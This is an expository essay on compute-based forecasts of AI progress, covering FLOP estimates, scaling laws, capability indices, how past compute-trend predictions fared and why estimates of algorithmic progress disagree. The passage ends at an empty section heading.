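# Compute-based forecasts of AI progress: their track record and what they imply for the next few years

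## How a compute-based forecast of AI progress works

A compute-based forecast predicts what AI systems will be able to do, and by when, from the computing power ("compute") that developers will have to build them. The approach grew out of the observation that successive generations of leading AI models have improved as developers trained them with far more compute. Compute is also easier to project than research ideas because it depends on chips, buildings and electricity, which have prices and delivery dates.

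Another way to forecast AI progress is to extend the trend in past test scores without modelling its causes. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) placed AI models on one capability scale and found that the best models gained about 0.55 units a year. They extended this trend to October 2028, when the projected score corresponds to software tasks that take a skilled person about 17 weeks (95% interval: 2.6 to 30 weeks). They call the forecast naive because it ignores the causes of the trend, so it would not change if one of them weakened. A compute-based model is meant to account for such changes, so its forecast should move if spending on chips flattens in 2027, but it relies on more assumptions, each of which can fail separately.

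### Counting compute

The basic unit of compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP in the run or runs that produce it. There are two ways to estimate it.

One way starts from the model. A language model consists of parameters (adjustable numbers) and reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words). When it predicts the next token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much again. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, therefore put training compute at six FLOP per parameter per token:

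$$C \approx 6ND$$

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. Meta's largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP (usually written 3.8e25), which matches the figure in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

The other way starts from the hardware. Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak rate of 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, according to NVIDIA, so about 1e15 FLOP per second. Real runs fall well short of the peak, because chips wait for data and for each other; the share they achieve is called utilization. Take 100,000 H100s at 40% utilization for 100 days, which is 8.64 million seconds:

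$$100{,}000 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times 8.64 \times 10^{6} \approx 3.5 \times 10^{26} \text{ FLOP}$$

That is about nine times the Llama 3 run. Utilization is the uncertain number in this calculation. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of very fast AI progress, also assumes 40%. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15% to 35% for ordinary training on the H800, a variant of the H100 with slower connections. They assume less for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), because the chips spend much of their time generating text. At 15%, the same 100 days yield 1.3e26 FLOP. The run takes 240 million chip-hours, which would cost $360 million to $720 million at the rental prices Denain and Wu assume, $1.50 to $3.00 an hour.

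R&D compute includes the final training run, experiments, synthetic data generation and models that a developer never releases, but not the compute for serving users. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, only about a tenth of it on the final runs of released models. For two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, they find shares of 23% and 12% respectively. These are shares of spending. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently, so the final runs' share of the actual FLOP is probably somewhat higher. The distinction between training compute and R&D compute matters for forecasting because a developer that moves its budget from final runs to experiments can lower its training compute in a year when its R&D compute grows.

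Forecasters measure a fleet of chips by its capacity, usually in H100-equivalents, rather than by the operations it has completed. *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains the method used by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends. It divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's peak rate, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives a central estimate of about 1.7 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI at the end of 2025, with compute over that year split roughly evenly between R&D and serving users.

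An H100-equivalent measures only a chip's peak arithmetic speed. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes an estimate from November 2026 that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. A count of H100-equivalents can therefore leave out much of what newer chips add.

### From dollars to a date

A compute-based model links four steps. Spending, multiplied by what a dollar buys and by the length of the run, gives physical compute. Algorithmic progress, meaning the yearly fall in the compute needed for a fixed level of capability, turns this into effective compute. A fitted curve turns effective compute into capability, and a threshold turns capability into a date. In symbols:

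$$C = S \times p \times u \times T$$

$$C_{\text{eff}} = C \times A$$

$$\text{date} = \text{first } t \text{ at which } f\big(C_{\text{eff}}(t)\big) \geq K^{*}$$

Here *S* is the dollar value of the chips at work on the run, *p* the peak FLOP per second that one dollar of chips buys, *u* utilization and *T* the run's length in seconds. *A* is the efficiency gained from better algorithms since some base year, *f* the fitted curve, and *K*\* the capability the forecaster cares about. (If *S* is rent instead of the chips' value, the bill already includes the run's length, and multiplying by *T* again would count it twice.)

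*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) provides a clean example of *A*, the least familiar term. The team trained a model named Chinchilla with the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a large range of tests, which means that effective compute had gone up even though physical compute had not changed.

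Every quantity in the chain grows by some factor each year, and the factors multiply. Forecasters like to work in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten, because OOMs can be added instead of multiplied. The table uses growth rates from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* for training compute and for chip performance per dollar. The threefold rate for algorithms is a placeholder because estimates vary widely.

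| Part of the chain | Growth per year | OOMs per year |
|---|---|---|
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | 0.17 |
| Spending, run length and utilization together (the remainder) | 3.4× | 0.53 |
| Training compute | 5× | 0.70 |
| Algorithmic progress (placeholder) | 3× | 0.48 |
| Effective compute | 15× | 1.18 |

The remainder is rough, because the price figure covers the years since 2023 and the compute figure those since 2020.

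Suppose that some capability needs a thousand times today's effective compute, or 3 OOMs. At 1.18 OOMs a year, it arrives in about two and a half years. If spending and run length stop growing while chips and algorithms improve as before, the rate drops to 0.65 OOMs a year and the wait nearly doubles, to 4.6 years. If growth stays at 1.18 OOMs a year but the threshold is ten times higher, at 4 OOMs, the capability arrives only about ten months later than first forecast. This partly explains why forecasters who disagree by large factors about the threshold can still name similar dates, and why they care so much about whether spending keeps growing.

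### What a scaling law predicts

The fitted curve needs evidence behind it, and the oldest evidence comes from scaling laws: formulas that relate a model's prediction error to its compute, size and data. In training, a language model guesses the next token of a text over and over. Its error, called loss, is high when the model gave little probability to the token that actually came. Kaplan and colleagues trained models of very different sizes and found that, with the budget well spent, loss falls as a small power of compute:

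$$L \propto C^{-0.05}$$

Ten times the compute cuts the loss by 11%, and a thousand times the compute cuts it by 29%. These returns are poor by most standards, but they are regular, and some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. This regularity gave developers a reason to pay for much larger runs.

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and split the loss into parts:

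$$L(N, D) = L_0 + \frac{a}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{b}{D^{\beta}}$$

The floor *L*₀ is the unpredictability of text, which no model can remove. The middle term shrinks as the model gets bigger, and the last one shrinks as the model is trained on more data. Both teams found that loss falls smoothly with scale, but they disagreed sharply about how to divide compute between model size and data. Given ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues would have made the model 5.5 times larger and the data only 1.8 times larger. Hoffmann and colleagues would scale both equally, by about 3.2 times each. Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of the difference to the learning rate, which sets how far the parameters move at each step. The earlier team had used one fixed learning-rate schedule for every run, which made training on less data look worse than it was.

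A careful fit needed this much revision after two years, which is a reason to be cautious about extrapolation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a scaling law as a local empirical model, with slopes that can differ from one experimental regime to the next. Developers' goals also matter. The 2022 results imply that about 20 training tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute, but, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, some developers deliberately go far above that ratio to get a smaller model that is cheap to run. Someone who estimates such a model's capability from its training FLOP count alone will rate it too highly.

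A more basic limit is that a scaling law of this kind predicts error on text, not whether a model can repair a program or plan an experiment. Models with lower loss tend to be more useful, as Chinchilla's test results suggest, but the formula can't predict whether the next 11% reduction in loss will turn failing code into working code or make no visible difference. Predicting that requires another fit, from compute to measured capability, which the scaling laws for loss support only indirectly.

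### Two yardsticks for capability

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models, into one score per model. Epoch AI's documentation lists 41 benchmarks. Ho and colleagues set out the method. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve σ, running from 0% to 100%:

$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(s \times (\text{capability} - \text{difficulty})\big)$$

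A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and *s* sets how steeply scores rise around that point. The fit estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once. Because many models have been tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks, it can compare two models that have no benchmark in common. The fit uses neither release dates nor compute, so any agreement between compute and the ECI is a finding rather than a result of how the index is built.

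The scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI fixed Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between scores are meaningful. A single score also doesn't show whether a model is better at some tasks than others. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models were stronger on a coding benchmark than their overall capability implied, and that several of them were weaker on one that involves images. Developers can also train toward popular benchmarks, which inflates the score.

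The other measure is the time horizon, from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. Skilled people attempt over a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long they take. An AI model then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve relating its chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the model a 50% chance of success. A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model works. It also doesn't mean that the model can do any two-hour office job, because people in offices rely on context that the tests leave out. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models have now reached that level. *Measuring AI Ability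 to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024.

The two measures can be roughly converted into each other. Ho and colleagues found that capability on their scale predicts the logarithm of the time horizon well (R² of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit), and when Epoch AI launched the ECI, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. At Epoch AI's current estimate of 14 points a year, that would mean a doubling about every four months. But both measures rely heavily on tidy tasks with clear success criteria, so their agreement is weaker evidence about messier work.

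### Slowdown, stall and three ways to be right

The rate of 14 points a year is for the best scores since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering). Models without such training improved by 6 points a year. Here, a slowdown means that capabilities still improve, but more slowly than in recent years. A stall means that the best ECI score rises by less than about 3.5 points in twelve months, a quarter of its recent yearly rate. This threshold is specific to this reference, and others are defensible. A return to 6 points a year would be a slowdown, not a stall.

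The year after GPT-4's release would have counted as a stall in this sense, yet much faster growth began within months of it. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and eleven months later the record was 126.5, held by Claude 3 Opus. The scores are also imprecise. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5, which set a record of 162.5 in June 2026, runs from 159.3 to 165.8, so it would be unclear whether a year with growth near the threshold was a stall.

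A past forecast can be right or wrong about three separate things: how fast inputs would grow, what capabilities a given level of inputs would produce, and when the predicted event would happen.

A 2024 exercise by Epoch AI forecasts only the inputs to AI progress. It starts from GPT-3, which took 3e23 FLOP to train in 2020. Growth of four or five times a year from there gives 1e25 to 3e25 FLOP by March 2023, when GPT-4 was released. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, 2e25 FLOP, is within that range, but the growth rate came from data that included GPT-4. Using only data from before GPT-3, Epoch AI found growth rates between 3.2 and 6.9 times a year, depending on the choice of models, which gives 8e24 to 7e25 FLOP. The GPT-4 estimate also falls within this wider range, which is about as precise a forecast as anyone could have justified in 2020.

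A forecast can get compute right and still get capabilities wrong. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, yet it scores 12 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Someone who ranked the two models by training compute alone would have put them in the wrong order, even with exact FLOP counts. The forecasting method can be adjusted to account for better algorithms or to use R&D compute instead of training compute, and either change may well be correct. But a change made after the result is known has only been fitted to past data, so it still has to be tested on new cases.

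Checking predicted dates is the most visible way to test these forecasts but the least informative, because errors can cancel. One forecaster might expect effective compute to grow by 0.9 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year and place the threshold 3 OOMs away. Another might expect 1.2 OOMs a year and place it 4 OOMs away. Both would predict that the event will happen in three years and four months, so even if it does, at least one of them had the wrong model.

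## Whether computing power grew as fast as forecast

Physical compute is the easiest part of the chain to grade, because it depends only on how many FLOP went into a model, not on what the model could do. Since 2020, the training compute of the largest models has grown by about four to five times a year. This is much slower than a well-known trend from 2018 implied, but the largest known training run has still used more than a thousand times as much compute as GPT-3. The evidence is good up to mid-2025 but thin after that.

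### A tenfold trend that did not last

OpenAI's 2018 analysis *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, better known as *AI and Compute*, estimated how much compute went into well-known AI systems from 2012 onward. The largest amounts doubled every 3.4 months, or grew roughly tenfold a year. AlphaGo Zero, which played Go, used 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition system. Custom chips helped, but most of the growth came from researchers finding ways to use more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them.

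OpenAI's researchers saw several reasons why the trend could continue for some years. The largest training runs used hardware worth only a few million dollars, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware. Companies also had large fleets of chips serving users, some of which they could switch to training. OpenAI thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would *not* continue in the short term. Because that claim is so cautious, it is harder to test than the tenfold rate.

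| Model | Released | 2018 trend, extended | Growth of 4–5× a year from GPT-3 | Estimated training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 1.7e24 | (starting point) | 3e23 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1.7e27 | 1e25 to 3e25 | 2e25 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5e29 | 4e26 to 1.1e27 | 5e26 |

The trend overshot by a factor of about 6 in 2020, 80 in 2023 and 1,000 in 2025.

Part of the problem was that the trend ended at AlphaGo Zero. Epoch AI treats that model and its sibling AlphaGo Master as outliers, because most of their training compute went into simulating games to produce data. Even without them, growth among models that ranked in the top ten by training compute when they came out slowed around 2018, to about 4.2 times a year. A plausible explanation, though Epoch AI isn't confident in it, is that early experiments were tiny compared with the chips already available, so researchers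 could scale up quickly until they needed large dedicated clusters, somewhere above 1e22 FLOP. Training compute for the largest language models followed a similar pattern. It grew very fast until about mid-2020, when it caught up with that of the biggest systems elsewhere in AI, and by about five times a year afterwards. A growth rate measured while a field is still catching up with existing resources is probably a poor guide to later growth.

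### The case that growth had to slow

In *AI and Compute* (January 2022), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn and Musser argued in detail that the tenfold trend was close to its end. They calculated training costs at Google's cloud rates. GPT-3 would have cost $1.65 million if the chips had run at full efficiency, and a model on the trend line at the end of 2021 would have cost over $450 million. If the trend continued, the cost would match that of the $3.5 billion National Ignition Facility by October 2022 and exceed US GDP by June 2026.

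Cheaper chips would barely delay this. If the compute a dollar buys doubled every two years, the cost of staying on the trend would pass US GDP in May 2027, less than a year later. Chip supply is a similar limit. Lohn and Musser calculated that by December 2025 a single model on the trend line would occupy every AI chip in every data center for three years. Because the trend grows tenfold a year, ten times as many chips would delay that point by only a year, so even a very large error in the estimated limit hardly changes when growth has to stop.

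They also called coordination arguably the main impediment to larger models, because chips that train one model together have to exchange results constantly, and at large scale this can leave them idle. They concluded that the trend would break within two to three years at the latest, and might already have broken, since GPT-3 had used less than a fifth of the computing power the trend implied.

They were right about the tenfold trend. They even came close on GPT-4, with a guess of at least 450,000 petaFLOPS-days, or 3.9e25 FLOP, about twice Epoch AI's later estimate. (This may be partly luck. They defined GPT-4 as a model with a hundred times GPT-3's parameters and worked out the compute from that.)

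Lohn and Musser's worry about coordinating many chips has proved less accurate. The largest system they described used 4,480 chips. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on about 25,000, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes leading systems with more than 100,000. Lohn and Musser also expected AI research to turn partly away from more compute, toward better algorithms and specialized applications. Algorithms did improve, but developers kept buying more compute, and training Grok 4 took about 1,700 times as much as training GPT-3. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 cost around $500 million to train, about what their trend line projected for the start of 2022.

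### How long could compute double every six months?

Also in 2022, researchers using the dataset behind Epoch AI's early trend estimates found that training compute was doubling roughly every six months (fourfold a year), a slower rate than OpenAI had found. They also asked how long this growth could last, using the reasoning in Carey's *Interpreting AI compute trends* (2018). Spending on training can't outgrow the economy forever, so at some point compute can grow only about as fast as chips get cheaper. That point comes later if chips improve faster.

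They considered three scenarios. If the cost of computation took 12 years to fall tenfold, the six-month doubling could continue for about 8 more years. If it took 7 years, and specialized chips helped a little, the doubling could continue for about 12. If it took 4 years and specialized chips helped a lot, it could continue for about 18. They gave the slowest scenario 75% of the weight, which puts the most likely end of fast growth around 2030. (They meant this to replace the assumptions about spending and prices in Bio Anchors, an influential forecast from 2020.)

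The resulting projection for the largest training run of 2025 was 8e25 FLOP, with a range of 2e25 to 1.4e26. At the start of that year, the largest run with a good estimate was Google's Gemini Ultra, at 5e25, well inside the range. By July, Grok 4 was at 5e26, several times the top of the range, so the projection was, if anything, too low. Its main claim, that growth of this kind could last until about 2030 even if chips improve slowly, can't be tested yet.

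### What the growth consisted of

In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the training compute of frontier language models had grown 5 times a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6 times. That estimate describes the past, but in 2024 Epoch AI had recommended 4 to 5 times a year as a baseline for future growth, which allows a fairer test than the earlier check against GPT-4. Starting from Gemini Ultra in December 2023, that rate gives 4.5e26 to 6.4e26 FLOP by July 2025. Grok 4's estimated 5e26 falls within that range. This is a good result, but it depends on a single model whose developer, xAI, didn't publish the number. Transformer reports other estimates that put xAI's largest run closer to 1e26, in which case the record for the largest training run had only doubled in 19 months.

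The growth had three main sources. Among the ten largest models at any time since 2018, Epoch AI finds that the number of chips per run grew by a factor of 1.69 a year, the length of runs by 1.53 and the speed of each chip by 1.41. On a logarithmic scale, more chips account for about 40% of the growth, longer runs for a third and faster chips for the rest. The three factors multiply to 3.6, somewhat less than the 4.2 measured directly, because different models lack different data. Chip utilization may also have risen by about 10% a year, but only 22 models have figures for it.

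Longer training runs can't keep adding to compute growth at this rate. Beyond a certain length, a developer does better to start later with better chips and methods. Epoch AI puts the limit at about nine months and expects the longest runs to reach it around 2027, with an interval of 2025 to 2029. Run length has grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020. If it stopped growing and nothing made up the difference, growth in training compute would fall from 5 times a year to about 3.6.

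Using more chips mostly means spending more money. According to Epoch AI, training costs have risen by 3.5 times a year. Its *Data Insights* reports that capital expenditure by hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centers, has quadrupled since GPT-4's release. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) puts the expected total for 2026 at nearly $700 billion. Some of this pays for data center leases, power contracts and the upkeep of older systems, so not all of it buys compute now. In 2018, OpenAI's researchers cited the world's $1 trillion hardware budget to show how far away the limits were. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch AI expects AI capital expenditure alone to approach that annual rate in 2026.

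### Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI had typically used about a hundred times more training compute for each whole-numbered GPT model than for the one before. On this pattern, GPT-5 would have used roughly 1e27 FLOP, but it very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

One reason was a shortage of chips. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs (the type of chip used for most AI training) at the start of 2025, and that a run of 1e27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 of them, probably more. Such a run would have occupied around half of OpenAI's GPUs for three months, when the company also needed chips to serve its users and run experiments. The old pattern of a hundredfold increase every two years requires ten times more capacity each year, which You considers unrealistic,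 while a hundredfold increase every three years requires about five times more. Even for GPT-4.5, OpenAI had to train across several clusters. *GPT 4.5* quotes Amin Tootoonchian, the company's chief system architect, as saying that the necessary compute was not available in a single one.

But the shortage explains only why OpenAI didn't train a much larger model. It had already completed a run of GPT-4.5's size, so it could presumably have done another. OpenAI must have chosen a smaller run for GPT-5 because something else offered better returns.

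Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to reasoning training. Developers first pre-train a model to predict text, then post-train it to be useful. Until 2024, they typically used about a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Suppose a model costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. Tripling the pre-training would cost another $400 million, while tripling the post-training would cost another $4 million. With the new reasoning methods, scaling up post-training improved the model at least as much as scaling up pre-training. Epoch AI estimates that these methods gave the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute, although this is a rough figure from limited data and varies by benchmark.

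OpenAI could in principle have applied the same methods to GPT-4.5. That would have required more experiments, each slower and more expensive on a larger model, and more post-training data than OpenAI probably had. OpenAI also faced pressure from competitors, especially Anthropic, whose models were better at coding. A smaller model ready by August was worth more to OpenAI than a larger one later. The smaller model was also cheaper to run, though Epoch AI is unsure how much that mattered.

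I find the two explanations convincing together, but both are reconstructions by outsiders.

For a while, the largest training runs did not produce the best models, and GPT-5 was the clearest case. In the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, most state-of-the-art models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. The fivefold yearly growth came from the largest runs, such as Grok 4, which wasn't markedly better than smaller competitors.

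### Did later models return to the trend?

The compute savings from reasoning training should shrink over time. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute is growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that starts at 1% of pre-training compute catches up within eight months, and tripling it then adds substantially to the total. Epoch AI therefore predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. Josh You was more cautious about the largest runs and expected no new pre-training run of 1e27 FLOP until 2027.

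OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but the prediction remains unresolved. Neither Epoch AI nor the developers seem to have published an estimate of training compute for Astra or any other closed frontier model of 2026 (one whose parameters the developer doesn't release). Epoch AI's summary of its findings still lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, and Epoch AI says it has limited data on closed frontier models after early 2025.

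Some commentators have guessed that the largest models of early 2026 used about 1e27 FLOP. A simple calculation gives a similar figure, since 200,000 H100s running for three months at 40% utilization would perform about 1.2e27 operations in 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the chip's peak rate. A run of that size in spring 2026 would be slightly below a line of fivefold growth from Grok 4. But this calculation only gives the compute a developer could have used, and OpenAI, for example, had enough chips in 2025 to repeat a run the size of GPT-4.5's and chose not to.

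The fivefold figure is an average over several years, so a substantial drop in growth in 2026 could easily go unnoticed. If training compute had grown fivefold for five years and then doubled in the sixth, the average would still be 4.3 times a year, which is inside Epoch AI's interval. Other forecasts are also becoming hard to grade. Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 1e26 FLOP by the start of 2027, after identifying Grok-3 as the first in February 2025, but nobody outside the companies can check that count if the models' compute is unknown.

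### Counting a developer's whole fleet

OpenAI's 2018 analysis measured compute per model because, OpenAI argued, this number was the most likely to track how powerful the best models are, more so than the capacity of the biggest data center. The switch to reasoning training weakened that argument, because a developer's models can now improve while its final training runs get smaller. A developer can also use a large model to write training data for a small one, which makes it unclear whether the large model's compute should count toward the small one's.

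Measuring a developer's total compute avoids most of these problems, and outsiders can check the figure against power use and spending. OpenAI is the only frontier developer to have disclosed its capacity over several years. The table shows its figures and Epoch AI's conversions of them.

| End of year | Power capacity | Approximate H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 103,000 |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 386,000 |
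| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1,743,000 |

OpenAI's power capacity roughly tripled each year. Its computing capacity roughly quadrupled each year, because newer chips perform more operations per watt, and was about 17 times larger after two years. The company's total compute therefore grew about as fast as the old trend in training compute, even in the year when its new flagship model used less training compute than its predecessor. Looking only at final training runs would have given the false impression that OpenAI had stopped scaling.

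These numbers have weaknesses too. OpenAI labeled the 2025 figure an estimate. Converting the figures to H100-equivalents requires assumptions about which chips OpenAI used, and the 90% interval for 2025 is about 1.25 to 2.2 million. Epoch AI gets a broadly similar result from reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing that year. The figures probably leave out the chips Microsoft uses to serve OpenAI's models to its own customers, which might add about 25%.

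A bigger problem is that total compute includes what is used to serve users, which doesn't directly make the next model better. R&D compute would be the best input for forecasting capabilities, but it is also the hardest to observe. OpenAI's R&D compute spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI. If a dollar bought about 1.5 times as much compute in the second year, R&D compute grew by roughly 2.7 times. This calculation is rough, and it compares spending over whole years with capacity at year-end, but it suggests that OpenAI's R&D compute grew more slowly than its total compute.

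The available evidence for 2026 is about spending. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that compute spending is growing about threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Total compute at the two companies was therefore still growing very quickly in 2026, though these figures don't show how the size of their training runs changed.

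## How much better algorithms add, and why the estimates disagree

Effective compute also depends on how much developers get out of each operation, which is far harder to measure than the number of operations. Published estimates of algorithmic progress range from about 1.6x to about 60x a year. Over three years, the lower rate compounds to about 4x and the higher rate to more than 200,000x. Much of the disagreement comes from researchers measuring different things under the same name.

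### Measuring a fall in compute

The basic method is to choose a level of performance, find the least compute that reached it in an early year and in a later one, and divide. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, did this for image recognition. Their target was the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 system, and they counted how much compute later designs needed to match it. AlexNet made 90 passes through the training images. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed about 4, or 22 times fewer, and each pass took half as many operations:

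$$22 \times 2.0 = 44$$

A 44-fold fall in seven years is about 1.7-fold a year, or a halving every 16 months. Moore's law, the historical pace of improvement in chips, would have given an 11-fold improvement over the same period.

The result depends on how long AlexNet's developers trained it. It had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 passes, and if they had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. The choice of target matters even more. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* found that estimates of this type can vary about tenfold depending on the benchmark and threshold. If the target is easy, an old design reaches it with a little more compute, so better algorithms seem to add little. If it is very hard, the old design might need an enormous amount of compute, so better algorithms seem to account for nearly all the progress.

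Estimates also depend on the direction of comparison, as *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) points out. One measure is how much more compute the algorithms of 2020 would need to match the best models of 2024. Another is how much less the algorithms of 2024 would need to match the best models of 2020. The two agree only if old and new algorithms benefit equally from extra compute. Hernandez and Brown defined effective compute in the first way, but their 44-fold figure uses the second, because nobody pays to train an outdated design at modern scale. They thought the figure probably understated progress on new capabilities. Scaling up DQN, a game-playing system from 2013, to the level of the Go program AlphaGo could easily have taken a thousand times as much compute as AlphaGo used, or more.

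### Estimates for language models

The threefold yearly rate that many forecasters use comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 with known scores at predicting text, and fitted them with a version of Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law in which each parameter and training token counts for more every year.

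$$N_{\text{eff}} = N e^{g_N (Y - Y_0)}, \qquad D_{\text{eff}} = D e^{g_D (Y - Y_0)}$$

Here *Y* is the year of publication, *Y*₀ is a base year, and *g*ₙ and *g*_D are the fitted growth rates. Compute is proportional to *N* times *D*, so the two rates add up to the growth rate of effective compute from better algorithms. The compute needed for a given score halved about every 8 months, so it fell by a factor of about 2.8 a year.

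The estimate is much less certain than its popularity suggests. The preprint gave a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months, or about 1.8 to 5.3 times a year. In the version published at the NeurIPS conference, Ho and colleagues gave a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months, or about 1.5 to 64 times a year. One reason for the uncertainty is that compute and algorithms improved together over these years, which makes their effects hard to separate. Another is the assumption that everyone's algorithms were equally good at any given time. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, showed that if the developers with the best algorithms also train the largest models, the fit attributes some of the algorithmic progress to compute, and the estimate is too low. If those developers train smaller models, the estimate is too high.

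The *Rosetta Stone* paper, which placed models on one capability scale, tries to avoid the first problem. Ho and colleagues assume that

$$\text{capability} = k \ln(\text{training compute}) + b$$

where *k* is the return to compute and *b* the quality of the algorithms and data. They estimated *k* from families of models that share a training recipe and differ mainly in size, so that *b* is the same within a family. Only three families had enough data, all from Meta's Llama series, and the average *k* was 0.168. With *k* fixed, they worked out *b* for the best models over time and found that it rose by 0.297 a year. The yearly fall in compute for a fixed capability is then

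$$e^{0.297 / 0.168} \approx 6$$

This figure depends heavily on *k*. Using Llama 2 alone gives a factor of 4 a year, using Llama 3.1 alone gives 20, and the full range is 1 to 50. A smaller *k* means compute helps less, so more of the progress must have come from better algorithms.

By the same calculation, if training compute stopped growing, algorithms alone would add about 0.3 capability units a year, a slowdown to a little over half the actual rate of 0.55. But the estimate ranges from 0.1 to 0.5 units, and the low end is less than a fifth of the actual rate, low enough to count as a stall. The calculation also assumes that algorithms would improve just as fast without more compute, which may well be wrong.

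### Catching up and moving the frontier

The highest estimates come from measuring how quickly other developers can reproduce an existing capability with less compute. Aaron Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examined models released from 2023 to 2025. For each of several scores on a benchmark index, he tracked the smallest amount of training compute any model had used to reach it. The median fall was 16-fold a year, and the weighted average was nearly 60-fold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports his overall guess as 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

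Each of these trends rests on a handful of models, so one inefficient model at the start can distort it. In an extreme example from Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the compute. xAI had used a lot of compute for the result it got, so a trend drawn from these two models would greatly overstate algorithmic progress. Extended to a year, it would imply a 5¹²-fold reduction in the compute needed, or about 240 million-fold.

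Even a perfect measurement of catching up would not give the rate a forecaster needs for the best models. Later developers know that the capability is achievable, and they often know roughly how. They can also use distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capability of its teacher, BERT, for about 3% of the training compute. That 3% leaves out the compute that went into BERT. Distillation can make an existing capability much cheaper, but somebody has to train the teacher first. (Leading developers can use it too, if they have a larger model that they haven't released.)

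*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation built on effective compute, lists this limitation: algorithms may reduce the compute needed for existing capabilities faster than they make new ones possible, and a single number for effective compute can't distinguish the two effects. Hernandez and Brown's argument about AlphaGo suggests that catch-up rates could instead understate progress, since the first system to reach a capability may already be far more efficient than anything before it. Forecasters therefore can't safely adjust a catch-up rate downward by a standard amount. Something like Scher's 20-fold figure is relevant to how soon smaller developers can match today's models, but I would put little weight on it when forecasting how good the best model will be in 2028.

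### Gains that depend on scale

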